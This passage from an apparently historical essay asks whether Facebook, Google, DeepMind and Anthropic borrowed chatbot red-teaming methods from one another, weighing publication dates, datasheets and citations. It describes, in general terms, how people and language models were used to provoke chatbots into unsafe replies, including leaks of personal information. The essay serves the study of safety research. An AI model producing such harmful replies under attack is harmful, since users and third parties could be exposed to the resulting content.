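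Training raised the largest model's share of safe replies from 88.0% to 95.2% on 1,458 held-out turns from the adversarial conversations. Training had a larger effect than model size, since the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 93.8% after training. The test used previously collected attacks, as did Facebook's test of its BAD-trained system.

Thoppilan and colleagues say that their way of detecting unsafe replies follows earlier work, including Facebook's 2020 paper. For adversarial testing, they point to Google's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, and to Dynabench, a platform for adversarial testing. They cite the 2021 paper on BAD only in a list of nine works on reducing harm. They had therefore come across BAD, and their procedure looks a lot like it, but they don't credit it for their adversarial testing.

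Google also promised its participants that it would not release the conversations. Later laboratories could therefore borrow LaMDA's ideas but not its data, so any borrowing would have left less evidence than DeepMind's use of the BAD dataset did.

### Independent discovery and copying

Sociologists have long collected cases of people making the same discovery separately. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

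Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates the argument with Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that independent discoverers respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that scholars had kept rediscovering this idea for centuries.

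Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, infers from the long lists of cases that several people are likely to have an idea once it is close to existing knowledge. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for such cases in more than 40 million articles by finding papers that independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found that breakthroughs tend to be made independently more than once, as Merton had argued, but that some were made far more times than his Poisson model predicts. If discoveries averaged two discoverers each, the model would predict six or more discoverers for only about one discovery in 60.

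According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that some discoveries fit the pattern of multiple discovery much better than others, and that the pattern doesn't account for discoveries made only once. Merton answered the second objection, but his answer makes his claim hard to refute, because anyone can say that a discovery made once would have been made again.

Merton's cases involve people who worked independently, but the chatbot researchers read one another's papers, and none of their teams was fully independent after 2020. A resemblance between two projects therefore needs closer examination.

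A choice shared by two projects is stronger evidence of copying if few teams would have made it independently. Similarly, two pupils who make the same strange mistake are more likely to have copied than two who give the same right answer. Suppose copying and independent work seem equally likely at first, and a copier would always reproduce the choice. If 80% of independent teams would also have made it, finding it in both projects raises the probability of copying only from 50% to 56%. If only 5% would have made it, the probability rises to 95%.

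Anthropic's demographic survey is a good check on this test, because Ganguli and colleagues say that it was similar to LaMDA's. Both surveys report education in three bands, with "high school or some college" as the lowest, and both use the same six age groups and the label "White or Caucasian". Few teams would choose that combination by chance, so even without the acknowledgement it would suggest that Anthropic had adapted Google's survey or that both had used the same template.

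### Choosing the worse of two replies

Facebook and Google had people mark individual replies as unsafe, while Anthropic had the attacker choose the more harmful of two. Like Facebook's BAD, Google also had three other people check each reply. Google could have taken its procedure from BAD, but the resemblance would be likely even without borrowing, because a team that wants to train a classifier needs labelled examples, and three is the smallest group of judges that always gives a majority on a yes-or-no question.

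Anthropic's method probably came from its own researchers' earlier work. Ganguli and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, and two of its authors, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later worked at Anthropic. Anthropic also had a chat interface from 2021, which it could adapt by asking for the worse of two replies instead of the better one. Ganguli and colleagues note that the method would work with any number of replies, but they chose two to keep the interface simple.

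In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues say that Anthropic's method of choosing the worst reply serves a similar purpose to their own adversarial probing. Although they knew about that method, they evidently didn't copy it, and instead asked whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule.

### Written rules

There is fairly strong evidence that DeepMind borrowed the idea of written rules from Google. Glaese and colleagues say that their rules "resemble" LaMDA's safety objectives, and they followed LaMDA in listing specific harms for raters who were probing a general rule. Thoppilan and colleagues had also called merging all the objectives into one safety score a key limitation of their work. They asked for the obvious next step, methods that could handle finer distinctions, which Sparrow's rule reward model then did.

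Glaese and colleagues describe a different origin for the rules. Their sources included published classifications of harmful language, a study of microaggressions and an in-house legal expert. They kept each rule short and self-contained because raters had to understand a new one for every dialogue.

If DeepMind had adapted Google's list, some of Google's more arbitrary decisions should have survived. The table compares several of them.

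| Subject | LaMDA's objectives | Sparrow's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | A risk of harm, with no stated exception | A kind of misinformation, with general questions about investment allowed |
| Medical advice | Part of a broader item on health and safety claims | A rule of its own |
| Legal advice | No item | A rule of its own |
| Stereotypes | Spread over items on slurs and on claims of inferiority | A rule of its own |
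| Claiming human feelings or identity | No item | Several rules |

A careful company would probably include financial and medical advice without seeing anyone else's list. Many countries regulate both, so a company lawyer would think of them at once, and Facebook trained a classifier in 2020 to keep its chatbot away from medical advice. The item on financial advice is therefore weak evidence of copying, even though Sparrow's raters seldom thought of it when they were looking for harm in general.

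Google and DeepMind differed in their more arbitrary decisions. DeepMind put financial advice in a different category and made an exception that Google had not. They differed most in how their chatbots could talk about themselves. Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate LaMDA's behavior after training with a reply that names "my dad" as the most beautiful person, whereas Sparrow's rules forbade it to pretend to be human.

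DeepMind's researchers also identified candidate risks using the categories in a 2021 survey of the risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and others. Ten of Sparrow's authors, including Glaese and Irving, had co-written that survey. Google's researchers refer to it too, describing their objectives as consistent with it.

DeepMind therefore probably wrote the contents of its list separately. It is less clear where the idea of having a list came from, because someone who borrows a general idea and works out every detail afresh will leave no arbitrary matches. LaMDA may well have suggested the idea or encouraged DeepMind to pursue it.

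### Attacks in reinforcement learning

Anthropic and DeepMind both used human attacks in RLHF. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind describe their reinforcement learning as "similar to" that of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, but say they went beyond Anthropic's proposals with self-play, search, detailed rules and attacks written by a language model. Human attacks are not on that list, which suggests that Glaese and colleagues thought Anthropic had already used them, but doesn't show that they got the idea from Anthropic.

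The two laboratories had a common source for RLHF, the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind that Ganguli and colleagues cite. Researchers at DeepMind therefore knew its methods long before Anthropic existed. Perez and colleagues had also suggested training a chatbot to make its bad answers less likely. A team with a collection of successful attacks and an algorithm for discouraging low-scoring replies could have combined them without much outside inspiration.

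The training also differed. Anthropic's chatbot wrote only one reply to each stored conversation, without Sparrow's self-play, and Anthropic trained one preference model on all its human feedback instead of scoring compliance with rules separately. DeepMind would probably have used attacks in RLHF without Anthropic's example, although it could have learned from Anthropic's results while refining the method.

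### The name "red teaming"

The term "red teaming" is much older than any of these projects, so none of the groups had to invent it. Facebook named its 2019 method after the build, break and fix contests and called its next dataset Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Google referred to "adversarial-intent conversations". DeepMind and Anthropic both put "red teaming" in the titles of their 2022 papers.

Anthropic didn't need to get the name "red teaming" from DeepMind, though it could have done so through Ethan Perez. Its researchers had already mentioned red teaming in their December 2021 paper on the prompted assistant, two months before DeepMind's paper came out, and two of them had co-written the 2020 report that recommended red team exercises.

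Ganguli and colleagues cite the 2020 report, DeepMind's paper and Facebook's 2019 project when they define red teaming. They also call BAD a "red team dataset". Applying the new name to older work can make the field look more unified in 2019 and 2020 than it was. A reader who learned of BAD from Anthropic's paper might assume that Facebook had set out to do red teaming and that Anthropic had continued the same programme.

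OpenAI also used the term. Ganguli and colleagues compare their work with the red teaming of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for which OpenAI chose experts in particular fields. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger worked on both the document about DALL·E 2's risks and the 2020 report, and Krueger also commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper. The term could have spread through these contacts without any of the attack methods.

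In DeepMind's Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues call the human task adversarial probing, but they also write of a "red team language model" and refer to attacks from both people and machines as red-teaming data. Anthropic's definition of red teaming includes the words "adversarially probe". The labs' choice of terms is therefore poor evidence of whether they used the same method.

### Common causes

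Projects can also resemble each other because their researchers faced the same circumstances. Using the same crowdwork platforms is one possible cause, but the papers only partly support it. Anthropic recruited most of its attackers through Mechanical Turk, whereas Google used a mix of its own staff and crowdworkers. Google hired the people who labelled the replies through a vendor.

The projects shared a need to give short tasks to people who were mostly not specialists. That favours simple instructions, limited conversations and coarse rating scales, whichever platform supplies the workers. It may also explain some of the shared weaknesses, which could have arisen without either team influencing the other. Thoppilan and colleagues report that most of their participants found common problems but not rare ones, and some of Anthropic's workers repeatedly used the same template.

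The researchers also knew about the same failures and had read many of the same papers. Facebook and DeepMind both mention Tay. Ganguli and colleagues cite 61 works, and 18 of them, mostly studies of bias and toxic language, are also among the 109 in LaMDA's reference list. This overlap could come from a shared background in the subject, but Anthropic's researchers also based a survey on the LaMDA paper, so they may have found some of those works there.

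Shared RLHF methods are the best-supported common cause, because the 2017 paper had authors from both sides and the later papers cite the same line of work. These methods explain the preference models and the basic training procedure, but not the attacks, since researchers had used RLHF to train models to summarise text and follow instructions without a team of people trying to provoke the models.

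Shared circumstances are enough to explain why several companies paid people to provoke a chatbot, labelled the results and trained on them. Testing this explanation would ideally involve a team that faced the same circumstances but had never heard of Facebook's work. The LaMDA team doesn't qualify, because its paper cites that work, and neither do the DeepMind and Anthropic teams.

### Working "in isolation"

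When Ganguli and colleagues write that they worked "in isolation", they mean only that they lacked a shared forum where they could discuss questions such as what to tell the attackers and how to label and analyse the data. They are not claiming independent discovery. They knew what other laboratories had published, but they say they were often unsure how to proceed even after reviewing the literature.

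Even in this narrower sense, the researchers were not fully isolated. Their brief list of example topics resembled BAD's, their demographic survey resembled LaMDA's, and they got advice on protecting workers by interviewing people in their professional networks. The remark fits best where they name no precedent for what they did, as with the 0-to-4 scale attackers used to rate their own success.

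## What publication dates can and cannot show

Anthropic's workers were attacking chatbots at least two months before DeepMind published its red-teaming paper on 7 February 2022, although Anthropic's own paper came out about six months after DeepMind's. According to the datasheet in Ganguli and colleagues' paper, a standard set of questions and answers about how a dataset came to exist, Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The order of publication therefore doesn't show that DeepMind had the idea first and Anthropic followed.

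### The chronology

Researchers in this field usually post a paper on arXiv, a free public server, and may present it at a conference months later. Entries with "by" in the table give the latest date the work could have been finished, inferred from a later event, usually publication. The researchers may have finished much earlier.

| Work | First public | Conference version | Data and experiments | Material released |
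|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, attacks on a classifier | August 2019 | November 2019 | By August 2019 | By November 2019 |
| Facebook, BAD | October 2020 | June 2021 | Main collection by October 2020 | By late 2021 |
| Anthropic, prompted assistant | December 2021 | – | Two-reply interface by December 2021 | Prompt, with the paper |
| Google, LaMDA | January 2022 | – | By January 2022 | Conversations withheld |
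| DeepMind, red LM | 7 February 2022 | December 2022 | By 7 February 2022 | Samples, with the paper |
| Anthropic, preference training | April 2022 | – | About 42,000 red-team comparisons from the prompted chatbot by April 2022 | Comparisons, by August 2022 |
| Anthropic, human red team | August 2022 | – | November 2021 to June 2022 | August 2022 |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | September 2022 | – | Still in use on 9 September 2022 | Rules and samples, with the paper |

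Conference dates are a poor guide to the order of events. The delay between first posting and conference was three months for Dinan and colleagues, eight for Xu and colleagues and ten for Perez and colleagues. A reader with only the conference date for DeepMind's red LM would place it after Sparrow, even though Sparrow used the same method to write some of its training questions. Citation years can also mislead. Both DeepMind papers cite BAD as a 2021 work, although Facebook had described it publicly in October 2020.

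The datasheet is much better evidence than a publication date, but it gives only months and leaves unclear whether November 2021 was the start of the main collection or of the pilot experiments that three of Anthropic's researchers took part in to refine the design. Researchers also fill in a datasheet at the end of a project, partly from memory. In this one, the answer to whether anyone had already used the dataset is "No", even though Anthropic had trained its preference models on comparisons from the same attacks. Perhaps whoever filled it in took the question to be about the released transcripts. These problems give little reason to doubt the collection period, which Anthropic could have checked against its own files.

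### What follows from a date

A publication date shows the latest time at which an idea could have originated. The writing, the experiments, the design and the conversation that started the project all came earlier, and papers rarely date any of them. Anthropic's human red teaming is an exception, with about nine months between the first attacks and the paper. As an illustration, if DeepMind's work on its red LM had taken as long, it would have begun around May 2021, though it may well have been quicker because nobody had to recruit and pay hundreds of attackers.

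A publication date can rule out influence from the paper itself, but not from earlier word of the research. Anthropic had finished collecting attacks by June 2022, so the Sparrow paper, published that September, cannot have affected how it collected them. But for some time before publication, DeepMind's researchers had been asking people to make the model break a single rule, and someone at Anthropic could have heard about it. There is no evidence that this happened.

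A paper can shape a feature of another project only if it comes out before the other team settles that feature, but private contact can do so as soon as someone has had the idea and mentions it. Publication dates usually don't show when the second team made its decision or when the first team had its idea. They settle whether one project influenced the other only in extreme cases, such as when the supposed borrower published first, and even then only for influence through the published paper.

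Drafts and ideas circulated before publication, so teams could have learned about each other's work privately. In their December 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues thank several people for comments on the draft, including Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. At least two people at a competing company therefore read about Anthropic's prompted assistant before the public could. Perez and colleagues thank 14 people for conversations, engineering help and feedback. Four of them (Jonathan Uesato, Po-Sen Huang, Lisa Anne Hendricks and John Mellor) later co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and they knew about using language models for red teaming before Perez and colleagues published on 7 February 2022.

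Ideas can also spread through talks, visits and hiring. Someone who changes employer may tell new colleagues about unpublished work right away, and Perez moved from DeepMind to Anthropic between the two papers.

The available dates therefore do not show which laboratory first began work on red teaming a chatbot. The datasheet gives November 2021 as the start of Anthropic's project, while 7 February 2022 is when DeepMind published. DeepMind must have begun earlier, since by then it had put half a million questions to Gopher and trained several attackers by reinforcement learning, but its start could have been before or after Anthropic's.

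Publication dates are more informative about whether Facebook came first. Facebook had published both of its projects by October 2020, before Anthropic was founded, so Anthropic as an organisation cannot have been earlier. Individual researchers could still have had the same idea at a previous employer, and DeepMind, which is older than either Facebook project, could have been trying something similar without publishing it.

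### Later versions and late citations

Papers change after they first appear, and the related-work section is one of the easiest parts to change. Authors add work they have just read or that has just come out, and conference reviewers often ask for more citations. A citation in a late version shows what the authors knew when they revised the paper, which may be a year or more after they designed the study.

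DeepMind's red LM paper is an example of the risk. Its conference version dates from December 2022, four months after Anthropic's red-teaming paper and three months after Sparrow. If that version cited either of them, a reader could wrongly conclude that Perez and colleagues had drawn on work that was not yet public when they first described the red LM. Anthropic also revised its paper in November 2022, after Sparrow had come out, so anyone using a citation from the revised text as evidence should first check that it was in the August version.

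The framing of a paper can also change. The title of Facebook's 2020 paper referred to recipes for safety, and its abstract presented attacks on chatbots as a way both to train safer models and to evaluate them. By June 2021, Xu and colleagues had put "Bot-Adversarial Dialogue" in the title. The new abstract introduces the attacks as a way to evaluate chatbots and lists training on the resulting data as one of two new methods. It also reports serious safety problems in three existing systems, GPT2, DialoGPT and BlenderBot, none of which the earlier abstract names. The core of the project was the same, and only the emphasis had changed. So a paper's account of its main purpose, especially in a later version, is weak evidence of why the project began.

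Going back to the first version only partly solves the problem. Anthropic's August text came about nine months after the first attacks. Perez and Sam Bowman helped to frame it, so the passages that compare the project with DeepMind's could reflect what they knew in the summer of 2022 rather than what the people who designed the task had read in the autumn of 2021.

The date of a cited work sometimes shows that the citation was added late. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* compares Sparrow's data collection with that of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. By then DeepMind had already collected ratings and retrained repeatedly, so BlenderBot 3 can hardly have inspired the procedure, and the paper doesn't suggest that it did. The paper also includes a sample conversation with Sparrow from 9 September, 13 days before DeepMind announced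 Sparrow. DeepMind was evidently still adding material in the last few weeks, and there is no reason to assume that the bibliography was finished earlier.

### Anthropic's red team and DeepMind's red LM

The table lists the ways DeepMind's red LM and Anthropic's human red team could have influenced each other, given their dates. An entry means only that the influence was possible.

| Period | DeepMind to Anthropic | Anthropic to DeepMind |
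|---|---|---|
| Start of collection, November 2021 | Private contact | Private contact |
| December 2021 to 6 February 2022 | Private contact | Anthropic's December paper, private contact |
| Later collection, 7 February to June 2022 | DeepMind's paper, private contact | Too late for the February paper |
| Writing-up, to August 2022 | DeepMind's paper, private contact | Too late for the February paper, but not for the December conference version |

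Anthropic began collecting attacks 10 to 14 weeks before DeepMind published its paper, so the paper cannot be the reason that Anthropic started. Anthropic must also have settled on at least a first version of the basic task before anyone could carry it out. The December 2021 paper, Anthropic's first public mention of the idea, supports this. In it, Askell and colleagues wrote that they "can use" an interface very similar to their existing one for red teaming, as if this were still a plan, but according to the datasheet the red team was already at work.

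The December paper could have influenced DeepMind. Perez and colleagues cite it, in a discussion of harms that a red team might not expect, as an example of training one classifier to detect many kinds of harm, so somebody on the DeepMind team had read it by February. But the paper had been public for less than ten weeks, and it has very little on red teaming and nothing on using a language model as the attacker. It probably affected a sentence in DeepMind's discussion but not the method. The date of the citation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because DeepMind's researchers could have known about Anthropic's plans from private conversations.

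From 7 February, Anthropic's researchers could read DeepMind's paper while their own workers were still attacking chatbots. Between 54% and 67% of the collection period fell after that date, depending on the exact days collection began and ended. The share of attacks that came after it may be different, but Anthropic doesn't report how many it collected each month.

The type of chatbot attacked gives a rough indication of when an attack took place. About 30% of the attacks (11,852) were on chatbots that used rejection sampling or RLHF. These must have come after some of the attacks on the prompted chatbot, because those earlier attacks supplied the training data. By April 2022 Anthropic had used about 42,000 comparisons from attacks on the prompted chatbot. At two or three exchanges per conversation, that is roughly 14,000 to 21,000 attacks, so a large part of the dataset existed by then.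 None of this shows how many attacks came before 7 February, because Anthropic could have trained its first preference model in January or in March.

Anthropic could have changed the task in response to DeepMind's paper. The datasheet mentions "continuous iterations to the task interface" during collection, though the stated reason was to reduce the risk of harm to participants. Anthropic may also have adopted the demographic survey, which resembles LaMDA's, partway through. Google published the LaMDA paper in January 2022, at least a month after Anthropic's collection began. If Anthropic's researchers took the survey from that paper and not from a shared template, they were still drawing on other laboratories' work after collection had started.

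DeepMind's paper had reported leaks of personal information, so attacks that tried to extract such information are the most interesting place to look for an effect of the paper. Anthropic's workers could easily have thought of these attacks themselves, but Anthropic could also have added the subject to its list of example topics in February. If nearly all of the 916 such attacks that Ganguli and colleagues found came after the paper, that would be a reason to suspect such a change. The public dataset doesn't allow this test, because it records the type and size of the chatbot, the worker's plan and rating, and an arbitrary number for each worker, but no dates.

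It is harder to believe that the February paper influenced the core of the task, even in these later months. Anthropic was already training on the comparisons by April, and switching from another format would have left it with much less usable data. It also kept using human attackers after DeepMind had shown that a language model could carry out the attacks. Any large effect the paper had on the project isn't visible in the method.

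Anthropic's researchers certainly knew about DeepMind's red LM when they wrote their paper, since DeepMind's first author was working with them. They describe DeepMind's method, say that the two projects found similar harms, and plan to compare manual and automatic attacks in future work. DeepMind's paper therefore very probably influenced how Anthropic presented its results. Anthropic's paper came too late to influence DeepMind's February text, but DeepMind could have used it when preparing the conference version.

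The dates show that DeepMind's published paper did not prompt Anthropic to start, and that Anthropic's published attacks did not give DeepMind its method. Most likely, Anthropic designed its task before seeing DeepMind's paper, read the paper partway through data collection, and used it mainly to explain where its own work fitted in. The dates support the first of these claims better than the other two, which depend on what the papers say and who wrote them.

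### Records that would settle more

Timestamps for the 38,961 attacks would be the easiest addition to the public record. Anthropic presumably has them, and publishing only the month of each attack would reveal very little about the workers. Researchers could then see whether the topics or tactics changed after 7 February, and whether workers had improved by the time they faced the protected chatbots.

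The version history of the interface code would be more informative about the design. Programmers normally date each change, so the history should show when Anthropic introduced the choice of the more harmful reply, the rating from 0 to 4 and the example topics, and whether any of them changed later. Payment records from Mechanical Turk and Upwork would provide an independent check on when paid work began, and might distinguish the pilots from the main collection.

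DeepMind's most useful records would be the first written proposal for the red LM and the logs of its early runs. A proposal from before November 2021 would show that DeepMind had its idea before Anthropic began collecting data, though perhaps not before Anthropic had planned to. Dated drafts from both laboratories would show more precisely than the public versions when each citation was added.

Interviews could uncover conversations that left no written record. The obvious people to ask are Perez, who can say when he moved and what he told his new colleagues; Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt, who led Anthropic's project; and Amanda Askell, Jackson Kernion and Jack Clark, who took part in the pilots. But people are bad at remembering when they first heard an idea, and after several years they may unknowingly reconstruct the story from the published papers. It would be best to interview each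 person separately and check the answers against dated documents. Finding no sign of contact in those documents would make borrowing only slightly less likely, because a casual remark can pass on an idea as simple as paying people to attack a chatbot.
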